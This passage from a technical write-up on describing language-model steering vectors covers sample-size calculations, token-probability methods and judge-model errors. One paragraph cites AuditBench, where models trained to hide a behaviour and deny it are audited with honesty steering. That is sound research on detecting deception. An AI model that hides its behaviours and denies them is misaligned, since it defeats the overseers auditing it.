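| no | yes | The vector does something else, and the description may be right. |
| no | no | Steering had no clear effect on these prompts, or the proposer missed an unplanned one. |

Only the first two rows count against the proposer. If most low grades fall in the third row, the method could describe vectors well and still get a poor average.

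High grades are easier to interpret, since the unsteered control shows that the proposer rarely guesses the behaviour. But both studies added the vector to the model that already had the planted behaviour, so the vector may have amplified something already in the model's weights. It could do less in the original model.

### Vectors built for a named trait

A fairer test would start from a vector whose own effect is known. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) comes close. The experimenters steer a model with a vector for a known bias and record how it completes sequences of numbers. Without access to the original vector, they train a new one to make the model reproduce those completions. To describe the new vector's effect, they generate text with it at many strengths and ask a language model to summarise the pattern. A judge scores the summary from 0 to 3 against the label of the original bias.

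The summariser receives the texts from every steering strength at once, from those that look unsteered to those that are incoherent, and has to find the informative range itself. This avoids having to choose a strength first and lets the summariser compare how an effect grows with strength, but much of the text will be either ordinary or incoherent.

This design is useful here because it includes a second measurement that involves no description. The experimenters compute the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity is high but the summary is wrong, the training recovered the vector and the fault probably lies in the sampling or the summary. If the similarity is low and the summary is wrong, the training may not have recovered the bias. In a control that used numbers from an unsteered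 model, the similarity and the summary's accuracy were both near zero. The summary can also be correct when the similarity is low, because vectors that point in different directions can promote the same behaviour, as Braun and colleagues found.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a related test on AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent that could sample from the model while a vector for honesty was active identified the hidden behaviour in 83–91% of cases, compared with 42–44% without steering. The agent had to describe the behaviour that the vector helped reveal, not the vector itself. A correct description of the vector would be something like "answers more candidly".

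The benchmark's original honesty vector reached 35–39%, slightly worse than no steering. The paper attributes the improvement to applying the vector differently and building it from new example texts. Two vectors for "honesty" can have very different effects, so even a vector built for a named trait needs checking before its name can serve as the right answer.

Ong and colleagues have already checked whether many vectors change their intended behaviour. Running the description procedure on the ones that reliably did, with their names hidden from the proposer, would remove most of the ambiguity. The intended effect is known to appear in the text, at least on the prompts they used, so a description that missed it would be a real failure. The grader could also use their table of side effects to recognise a description that was correct but named something other than the intended behaviour.

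## How many samples are needed

The proposer can identify a trait only if it appears enough times in the texts, and a few dozen texts are often sufficient. The judge may need to score hundreds of texts to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Enough texts to notice a trait

If a trait is true of a share *p* of steered texts, the chance that *n* independent texts contain no example of it is

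(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a vector raises the share of texts that mention the sea from 2% to 7%. In a batch of 20 steered texts, there is a 23% chance that none mentions the sea and a 35% chance that exactly one does. More than half of such batches therefore contain too few mentions to reveal a pattern. Unsteered texts also mention the sea occasionally, which makes the effect harder to detect. When 20 steered texts are compared with 20 unsteered ones, the sea appears in more of the steered texts 63% of the time, in equally many 27% of the time, and in fewer 10% of the time.

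| Share of steered texts with the trait | Texts for a 95% chance of at least one example | Texts for an 80% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 7% | 42 | 60 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |

These numbers are minimums, because any two small sets also differ by chance, and some of those differences will look larger than three mentions of the sea. When a trait is common in both sets, examples are easy to find, but the difference in frequency is harder to judge. For example, if a vector raises the share of happy endings from 40% to 60%, a proposer given 20 samples from each set has to compare about 12 happy endings with 8.

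### One large batch or several small ones

Szablewski and colleagues gave their proposer all 240 texts at once, which could total about 123,000 tokens. Pope and colleagues used 20 pairs of short answers, and a whole request averaged between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Neither study compared one large batch with several small ones made from the same texts. Halving the set of 240 texts made little difference, though, so for a conspicuous behaviour much of that input was probably unnecessary.

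Small batches give the proposer several chances. In the persona experiment, the proposer missed the planted trait in many single contexts, but never in all 35 contexts of a run. Even if each batch had only an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 35 would succeed 97% of the time.

Splitting the texts into batches can hide a rare trait. If each steered text has a 7% chance of mentioning the sea, about eight of 120 will mention it. If the 120 are split into six batches of 20, the chance that at least one batch contains three or more such texts is only 65%. The undivided set almost certainly contains that many, but the proposer may not notice eight mentions scattered over 120 texts. The pair-by-pair pipeline of Kempf and colleagues avoids this problem because it lists differences for each prompt separately and then adds them up.

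Small batches also tend to reveal the same obvious difference repeatedly. Pope and colleagues' pipeline has an optional step to counter this. Once there are ten descriptions, a language model summarises their themes, and later requests to the proposer include an instruction to look for something else.

It seems sensible to start with several batches of 20 to 30 texts per side, and to tally differences over a larger set if none found in those batches survives testing.

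### Enough texts to confirm a difference

Let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the true rates of a trait in steered and unsteered text. With *n* independent texts per side, the standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / *n*)

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that large, about half of all experiments will miss it, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it rises to 80%. This chance is called the power of the test, and 80% is the customary target. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

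*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 texts per side (7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01). A rise from 2% to 7% takes about 270, and one from 10% to 15% takes about 680. Both of these rises are five points, but the second needs more texts because the count of a more common trait varies more from sample to sample. The software library *evalci* has a function for this calculation.

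If the judge gives scores from 0 to 100, the relevant quantity is the AUC. Pope and colleagues derive the sample size in the same way. For equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts, *N* in total, the standard error of the AUC is roughly 1/√(3*N*) when there is no real difference. Their test is one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96:

*N* = (1.645 + 0.84)² / (3 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

Detecting an AUC of 0.60 takes about 100 texts per side, and detecting an AUC of 0.55 takes about 400, because halving the distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of texts needed.

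This formula assumes that tied scores are rare, so it is wrong for yes-or-no answers. For example, rates of 15% and 5% correspond to an AUC of 0.55, but a one-sided test comparing them needs only about 110 texts per side, because most pairs are ties and the AUC therefore varies much less. Both formulas also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A noisy judge increases the number of texts needed in every case.

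### More candidates, larger samples

When a proposer has written *M* candidates, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/*M*. The following numbers of texts per side give 80% power at that threshold.

| Difference | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 135 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% against 5% (two-sided) | 140 | 230 | 340 |
| AUC of 0.60 (one-sided) | 100 | 190 | 300 |
| AUC of 0.55 (one-sided) | 410 | 780 | 1,180 |

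Going from one candidate to 135 raises the required sample less than threefold. The judge can score the same texts for every candidate, so the number of texts to generate grows much more slowly than the number of judgments.

The table overstates the number of samples needed if many candidates are right, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens with each one accepted. In Pope and colleagues' distillation test, with 120 judgments for each of 135 descriptions, if only one difference had been real, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.68 to pass. Most of the descriptions passed, so an AUC of 0.59 was enough for the weakest of them.

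A test that rejects every candidate description may still have missed small effects. Pope and colleagues' unlearning test used 400 judgments per description. By their formula, that is enough to detect an AUC of 0.62 with 80% power when there are 135 candidates, but the test would usually miss an AUC of 0.55.

The difference measured on the texts the proposer saw is a poor basis for choosing a sample size. For Zhong and colleagues' legroom finding, for example, the difference fell from 0.38 on those texts to 0.16 on unseen ones. The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so someone who planned for 0.38 would have collected less than a fifth of the texts needed.

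### Why six texts from one prompt are not six independent texts

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. If a steering experiment used this prompt, most of the texts would mention water with or without the vector, and a sixth answer would add little to the first.

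Researchers disagree about how similar such answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, as measured by an embedding model. Schaeffer and colleagues object that, among pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, 20–32% also score above 0.8. The number of samples needed depends less on overall similarity than on whether the trait being tested tends to be the same in all answers to a prompt.

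The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this. It is the share of a trait's total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

If ρ is 1, all answers to a prompt agree on the trait, and if it is 0, they are no more alike than answers to different prompts. With *m* prompts and *k* texts from each, the effective sample size is

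*n*eff = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Suppose there are 20 prompts with six texts each, and ρ is 0.3. The 120 texts then count as 120/2.5 = 48 independent ones. Adding more texts per prompt cannot raise this number above *m*/ρ, which is about 67 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for repeated ratings of a single item.

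With too few prompts, generating more texts therefore can't bring the effective sample size up to the target. At ρ = 0.3, getting the equivalent of 140 independent texts takes more than 42 prompts. With 140 prompts, one text from each is enough. With 100 prompts, it takes two from each, or 200 texts in total, and with 60 prompts it takes six from each, or 360 in total.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, can differ widely between traits. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), 12 models suggested uses for a plastic bottle, with 100 answers to each of ten versions of the prompt. The paper's figures imply that ρ for a given model is about 0.8 for the originality of the ideas and 0.3 for the number of ideas. Some of the prompts asked for unusual ideas, which probably explains much of the correlation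 for originality. A pilot with several texts per prompt is the best way to estimate ρ for another trait and set of prompts.

Ignoring the correlation can make a result look much more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that, on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, correcting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The effective sample size was therefore about a ninth of the number of questions.

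A small number of prompts also makes the correction unreliable. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, such corrections normally need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false positive 8–12% of the time. The 20 prompts common in steering studies may be enough for a proposer but are too few for a reliable test.

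### What pairing by prompt recovers

The figure of 48 applies if the steered and unsteered texts come from unrelated prompts. If they come from the same prompts, analysing the difference between the two texts for each prompt cancels whatever the prompt contributes to both.

How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation across prompts between the steered and unsteered rates. If the rates vary equally between prompts in both sets, the effective number of texts per side becomes

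*n*eff = *mk* / (1 − ρ + *k*ρ(1 − *r*))

With the same 20 prompts, six texts per prompt on each side and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size per side is 48 for *r* = 0, 75 for *r* = 0.5 and 171 for *r* = 1. When *r* = 1, the 120 texts on each side give a more precise comparison than 120 independent texts would, because pairing removes all the variation between prompts.

Pairing helps most when a trait depends heavily on the prompt and the vector shifts it by a similar amount on every prompt. For example, some prompts call for dialogue and others don't, but a vector might make dialogue slightly more common in both. Pairing hardly helps with a trait that almost never appears in unsteered text, such as submarines in bedtime stories, because an unsteered rate near zero on every prompt cannot predict the steered rate. It also helps little if the vector increases the trait on some prompts and decreases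 it on others.

On tests with right and wrong answers, pairing usually removes most of the variation between questions. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, after pairing, randomness in individual answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. When this happens, sampling more answers per question helps. Steered and unsteered runs of one model might be even more alike than two different models, unless the vector's effect reverses on some prompts.

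### When to add prompts and when to add texts

Adding prompts can improve precision more than generating extra texts per prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 questions and two models whose average scores on each question correlate at 0.5. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the paper's formula, unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 6.6 points, while ten times as many questions with one answer each would lower it to 4.2.

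Generating extra texts per prompt makes sense when suitable prompts are scarce, for instance because the effect appears only in answers about tax law, or when a pilot shows that most of the variance remaining after pairing is between texts from the same prompt. Someone describing many vectors can generate ten unsteered texts per prompt once and reuse them for every vector. With one steered text per prompt, using ten unsteered texts instead of one nearly halves the within-prompt variance in the comparison.

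The sample sizes below assume ten candidates, yes-or-no judgments, 80% power, ρ = 0.3 and two held-out texts per prompt on each side. The last column shows the reduction if pairing works well (*r* = 0.8).

| Effect | Texts per side for the proposer | Independent texts per side for the judge | Held-out prompts without help from pairing | Held-out prompts if pairing works well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
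| strong (2% to 50%) | 20 | 16 | 50 | 50 |
| moderate (5% to 15%) | 100, in five batches | 230 | 150 | 95 |
| weak (10% to 15%) | at least 300, with differences tallied | 1,160 | 750 | 475 |

A strong effect requires 50 prompts because that is the minimum for a reliable test. Otherwise, 16 independent texts would be enough. For an unknown vector, the moderate row is a reasonable starting point. If nothing passes, the experimenter can move to the weak row with a fresh set of held-out prompts. Adding texts to the old set until something passes would raise the rate of false positives.

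Judging costs little for a single vector. In the weak row, without help from pairing, the test needs 3,000 texts and 30,000 judgments. Pope and colleagues paid about three cents for 400 judgments of short answers, so at that rate the judging would cost less than three dollars. Judging a million sparse autoencoder features the same way would cost over two million dollars, plus the cost of generating three billion texts.

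## Describing a vector from next-token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token before it picks one, and anyone who can add a steering vector can usually read those probabilities too. One can therefore run the same prompts with and without the vector, list the tokens whose probabilities change most, and have a language model summarise the list. This takes far less computation than generating and judging hundreds of texts, but one can learn little from a list of tokens about how a whole text changes.

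### Reading the change directly

For each token *t*, the quantity to compute is

Δ(*t*) = average over prompts *x* of [*P*steered(*t* | *x*) − *P*(*t* | *x*)]

If a vector raises the probability of a word from 1% to 2%, detecting that rise in sampled text with 80% power takes about 2,300 sampled positions with the vector and another 2,300 without it. Reading the probabilities directly takes one run with the vector and one without for each prompt, and gives the change for every token in the vocabulary. The result has no sampling error, but it depends on the choice of prompts. A word that gains 50 percentage points on one prompt out of 32 and nothing on the others has an average gain of only 1.6 points.

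Some methods instead compare logits, the raw token scores that the model converts into probabilities, and these can produce a quite different list of tokens. If a token's logit rises by 5, its probability might go from one in a million to about 150 in a million, and a reader would almost certainly never see it in the steered text. A common word that goes from 20% to 25% gains only about 0.3 in logit relative to the other tokens, but it will appear noticeably more often. Sorting by change in probability therefore favours words that already suited the prompts. Sorting by change in logit can reveal what the vector promotes even when the prompts make those words very unlikely, but the resulting description may be of an effect that never appears in the text.

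### Scoring a description by how expected it becomes

Paulo and colleagues used probability changes to describe sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. Their explainer, the language model that summarises the list, was Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, it received ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probabilities rose most and the size of each increase. Its instructions included solved examples. In one, steering raised the probability of "4" by 0.11 after "Given 4x is less than 10," and that of "one" by 0.14 after "For some reason", and the correct summary was "numbers".

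They then tested each description on eight-token steered and unsteered continuations of 30 other prompts. A scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, read each continuation followed by a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, with the description filling the gap. The score measures how much more probable the description becomes after steered text:

*S* = average over prompts of [log *p*(*z* | steered text) − log *p*(*z* | unsteered text)]

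Here *z* is the description and *p* is the scorer's probability for it. If the scorer gives "fruits and vegetables" a probability of 0.02 after a steered passage and 0.001 after the unsteered one (invented numbers), that prompt contributes log 20, or about 3. A description that fits both sets equally well scores around 0. The same description appears in both terms, so a long or unusual one doesn't lose points merely for being improbable. The scorer also doesn't have to classify an eight-token text as mentioning fruit or not, as a yes-or-no judge would.

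Two controls show that the score measures something specific to the feature. In one, Paulo and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, so that each feature's text was scored against another feature's description. In the other, they used features from the randomly initialised autoencoder. The real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control, especially at greater strengths.

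At layer 32, features that were hard to describe from the text that activates them tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of them made the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fitted the passages on which it was active. This makes sense for a late layer, where a feature's activation can depend on everything the model has computed so far, while its effect on the next word may be simple. But the correlation was weak, and it largely disappeared in the early layers, where few features had an effect that anyone could describe from eight tokens. It was also weak in the last layer, for reasons Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain.

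### TokenChange and VocabProj

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions from two methods that use only outputs.

TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, with and without the feature fixed at a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit over all positions, then gives the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

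VocabProj computes *W* · norm(*v*) without running the model. These are the token scores that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for an extremely strong vector, and VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. At ordinary strengths, the vector also changes what later layers compute, and VocabProj leaves out those changes. This probably explains why its descriptions predicted steered text worse for features in early layers, which have many layers after them.

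For a single vector, both methods take very little compute. Finding activating text typically means running the model on about 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, whereas TokenChange runs it on about a thousand tokens, once with the vector and once without it. However, one scan of the passages covers every feature in the model, while TokenChange needs a new steered run for each, so beyond about 3,000 features the scan processes fewer tokens.

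### How well the descriptions matched steered text

To test the descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They did this at four steering strengths, two positive and two negative, chosen by KL divergence, which gave a set of 12 texts per feature. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then read a description and three of these sets, one from the described feature and two from random other features, and had to choose the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

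Unlike the comparisons with unsteered text in earlier sections, this test uses three sets of text that all come from steered runs, so a description such as "repetitive" gains little by matching damage that any steering might cause. But the two random features will usually be unrelated to the right one, so a vague description can still score well. "Nature" would probably do as well as "birdwatching" if the other two sets were about law and football.

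The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with margins of error of two to three points. The first two columns cover autoencoder features. The last covers neurons, the individual units in a layer, which researchers can amplify in the same way.

| Basis of the description | Gemma 2 2B features | Llama 3.1 8B features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| activating text | 49.2 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
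| VocabProj | 56.5 | 64.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 54.9 | 72.0 | 43.8 |
| both token lists together | 63.0 | 67.4 | 44.3 |
| all three descriptions joined | 66.9 | 75.4 | 44.6 |

For the Gemma features and the neurons, descriptions based on either token list beat those based on activating text by five to nine points. For the Llama features, TokenChange only tied with activating text, and VocabProj was clearly worse. Combining all three sources gave the best results for both sets of autoencoder features. When the test was instead to predict which sentences would activate a feature, activating text did better than either list.

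The fourth row may be the most relevant for a difference-of-means vector, since it doesn't require collecting activating text. Combining the two lists helped a lot for Gemma but did worse than TokenChange alone for Llama.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared by hand the VocabProj and activating-text descriptions of 100 features for which both had passed. The two descriptions were much the same in 41% of cases. In 23% the VocabProj description was more general, in another 23% the two described complementary aspects, and in 13% they had no clear relation. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promoted the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who steered with it relying on the activating-text description might be surprised by the result.

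For simplicity, their descriptions don't distinguish between what a feature promotes and what it suppresses. A description of a steering vector should make this distinction, because "birds" is a poor summary of a vector that stops the model from mentioning birds. The explainer can easily do this by summarising the two ends of the token list separately.

### Descriptions that cover the list too easily

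A broad description can match almost any list of tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, ran into this problem when they built an agent that describes features and revises its descriptions. Their first score was the share of the ten most promoted tokens that a description covered, and vague descriptions did well on it. They therefore added a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppresses:

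output score = (logit gains covered − logit losses covered) / total logit gains

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Monday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers gains of 5 out of 6 and no losses, so it scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same gains but also the loss for "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58.

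On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, TokenChange descriptions averaged 27.8% on this score and the agent's descriptions averaged 66.7%. TokenChange scored lowest in the earliest layer, at 11%, and highest in the latest layer tested, at 46%. In one case, the agent's first description combined "added" with words about supplements. Over five rounds, the agent narrowed it to words for adding in several languages, excluding related words such as "extra", and the description reached 93%.

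The gap probably overstates how much better the agent's descriptions are. The agent saw its score after each round and could revise up to ten times, so it was optimizing for the test. The score also uses contexts in which the feature is already active, whereas TokenChange normally uses random passages. And a description that matches a token list may not match generated text. Still, summarizing one list once clearly leaves room for improvement. The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with 4,840 for TokenChange, although the agent's total includes describing the feature's inputs and how they relate to its outputs.

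The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens are noisy. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that they often include unrelated or random terms, and uses a language model to filter these out. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instructs the explainer to consider output tokens only if they form a clear pattern, and then to prefer a specific pattern, such as one city, over a broad category. For an unknown steering vector, it also makes sense to let the explainer answer that there is no pattern, because otherwise it will probably find a theme in any forty tokens.

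### When the projected tokens are the wrong ones

VocabProj can produce a clear and consistent list that has little to do with the vector's effect. For example, the early-layer feature from Arad and colleagues that made the model repeat "school" has five spellings of "primary" as its top projected tokens, so VocabProj would describe it as promoting "primary". Liu and colleagues see the same pattern more generally in shallow layers, where the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature.

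Arad and colleagues check this quickly by steering the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and seeing whether any of the top 20 projected tokens becomes likely. The score is close to 0 if none does and close to 1 if one becomes almost certain. The "primary" feature scored 0.000005, and the hair feature, which did make the model write about hair, scored 0.81. The check takes a single run of the model, so there is little reason to skip it before trusting a projected list.

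The projection works for only some difference-of-means vectors. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the top tokens were "wow", "trembling" and "prelude" for a surprise vector, and "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" for a vector meant to represent programming with dates. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found many words for caution among the top tokens for a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, but the lists for the paper's other tasks weren't readable.

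The evidence is also divided on whether a readable list means that a vector steers well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the projection predicts which layers and concepts are suitable for steering, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning through trained steering vectors, found that the vectors with more readable tokens didn't steer better. These results can both hold if the relationship depends on what the vector is for. The first study used concepts with a target token, where steering mostly means promoting that token, but better reasoning has no such token. Some of the trained vectors promoted words of contrast and reconsideration, but a reader couldn't tell from that list whether the model had become better at correcting its mistakes or just wrote "however" more often.

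### What single tokens leave out

The first token of an answer is often no help in telling what a vector does. The steered joke from Minder and colleagues' cat-loving model began with "Sure", as many unsteered answers probably do. TokenChange partly avoids this problem by averaging over many positions. But to compare probabilities at a later position, both runs must be given the same preceding text, so the steered model can't change that text as it would if it were writing freely. If a vector makes stories end happily by introducing a helpful stranger in the second paragraph, steering may not change the probabilities at the end of a story written without it.

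Small changes in probability can also add up over a text. Suppose a vector raises the chance of starting a bulleted list from 1% to 3% at each of 20 sentence breaks. The change would be easy to overlook in a table of token changes, but the share of answers that contain a list would rise from 18% to 46%. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) explains that structure in particular builds up this way because a heading or list item makes more of the same likely, whereas a choice of punctuation has little influence on what follows. Once a list has begun, the next bullet is likely with or without the vector, so measuring token probabilities at that point wouldn't reveal the effect either.

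Other effects have no characteristic tokens. Steering can make an answer more condescending, less well organised or worse argued through ordinary words that also appear in unsteered answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same point about features that track a token's position in the text, which no word in the vocabulary expresses. Describing effects like these requires reading whole answers. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a language model to compare steered and unsteered responses to general instructions and infer the concept behind each component vector it extracts.

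Token lists still provide extra candidates for little compute. They are most useful for effects on particular words, where they can be more precise than a reader of the text. For example, steering against Ronge and colleagues' feature for the letters "coff" on the funeral prompt should visibly lower the probability of "coffin". A candidate from a token list needs the same test on held-out samples as any other. If "mentions the sea" comes from a reliable rise in probability but fails that test, the vector may well promote the word, but too weakly at that strength to make a detectable difference in a few hundred texts.

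## Errors of the models that write and judge descriptions

The proposer's mistakes usually do limited harm because a wrong description should fail on held-out samples, but no later step catches the judge's mistakes, so they are more serious. Most measurements of these mistakes come from ordinary text, though a few studies have compared judges with people on steered text.

### Mistakes by the proposer

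A proposer will nearly always name a difference, whether or not one exists. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), five models had to explain the rule behind various number series, some of them random. On the random series, they succeeded only 12.8% of the time on average, because they tended to assert a rule that didn't hold. When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, the average rose to 75.8%, although one model stayed at 30%. This is a reason to let the proposer answer that it sees no clear pattern, as with the explainer of a token list. Pope and colleagues didn't give GPT-5 this option, and in their unlearning test it described a difference for every group of Persona prompts.

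A proposer might also favour a familiar description, such as "more formal", or give too much weight to one vivid sample, such as a single murder among 20 answers about gardening. No one seems to have measured either tendency directly in comparisons of texts. The closest evidence for the first is in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025), which reports that language models distinguish some grammatical constructions that human speakers don't recognise. Dunn and Eida then simulated a linguist who wrongly believed in these constructions and tested the belief on the models, and the tests overwhelmingly confirmed it. A judge may likewise be unlikely to reject a mistaken idea that it shares with the proposer.

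Relying too much on vivid samples is easier to guard against. In one of Pope and colleagues' descriptions, GPT-5 cited by number the texts it had relied on. If a proposer always does this, a reader can quickly spot a claim that rests on one or two texts.

The order of the material can also affect a model's output. *ResearchBench* (2025) had models rank scientific hypotheses, examined 100 of their errors, and attributed 83 to the order of comparison rather than the content. Describing steered text is a different task, but this result is a reason to rank candidate descriptions by their scores on held-out samples instead of asking a model which looks best. Shuffling the texts and varying which set comes first across batches guards against order effects when a model proposes descriptions.

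### Biases of the judge

Position bias, the best-known problem of judges that compare two texts, has become much smaller. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is sent again. For two models from 2024, the figures were 37% and 21%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, though on a benchmark of deliberately difficult pairs. Neither study used steered text. A judge that reads one text at a time, like the one Pope and colleagues used, can't have this bias.

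Length and tone still affect recent judges' verdicts. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 models became more likely to reject it, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. Rewriting answers in an angry, sad, fearful or cheerful tone also changed verdicts, although it may have made the answers less clear. These judges were choosing the better answer, not checking whether a description fits. But steering often changes length and tone, so any such errors would mostly affect one of the two sets of text.

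Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, may appeal to someone with thousands of vectors because they cost less. In the same study, they cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models at the median. All eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed position bias and reacted to tone.

Self-preference means that a model rates its own text too highly. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers on one benchmark 0.41 points higher than the average judge did, and scored every other model's answers lower than the average judge did. The study didn't involve steering. In a steering experiment, the same model writes the steered and unsteered texts, so most of the bias should cancel out. But if steering makes the text less like the model's usual writing, a judge based on the same model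 could favour the unsteered texts, particularly on a flattering description such as "is well reasoned".

Judges also tend to be lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that they reliably accept correct statements but often fail to reject incorrect ones. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decided whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Neither result concerns steered text or vague descriptions, but a vague description such as "is engaging" gives a judge few reasons to reject it. If the judge accepts it for 95% of texts in both sets, *V* is about 0 and the description rightly fails. Leniency is a bigger problem when it varies with the material, as it did in *CyclicJudge*, where Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

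### How judges compare with people on steered text

Judge models agree well with people on what a steered text is about, but less well on its fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) rated 1,200 texts from steered, prompted and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. They compared their ratings with a judge model's using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for whether a concept was present and 0.62 for fluency.

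*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) shows the same pattern for steered diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Two annotators agreed with the judge on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic and 89% for formality, but only 73% for fluency, and 55% when the fluency score was middling. The annotators saw the judge's answers before marking whether they agreed, which probably raised all these figures. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge labeled steered answers as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time.

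Judge models agree less with people on traits that call for more judgment, partly because people also disagree with each other about them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites an earlier test in which ratings of steered text had a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and humans, and 0.57 between human raters. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, 15 people's ratings of the quality of analogies had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's. The correlation was 0.50 for the Llama model, on which steering had little effect. Small differences between texts are harder to rank consistently, so a judge is probably least reliable on vectors that have little effect.

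An overall agreement figure can't show whether a judge makes the same errors on steered and unsteered text, which can matter more for testing a description than how many errors the judge makes.

### Equal errors shrink a difference

A judge's sensitivity is the chance that it says yes when a trait is present, and its specificity is the chance that it says no when the trait is absent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate of yes answers that results:

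observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets, subtracting the unsteered rate from the steered one gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the measured difference is 0.7 times the true one. Suppose a vector raises the share of texts with a joke from 20% to 40%. The judge will label 24% of texts as having a joke without the vector and 38% with it, a difference of 14 points instead of 20.

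Judging errors make real effects harder to detect. Confirming a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 independent texts per side with a perfect judge. With a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the expected measured rates are 13.5% and 20.5%, and the same test needs about 450 texts per side. If the error rates are the same on both sides, they don't create a difference where there is none, and they don't reverse a real one as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

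### Unequal errors create a difference

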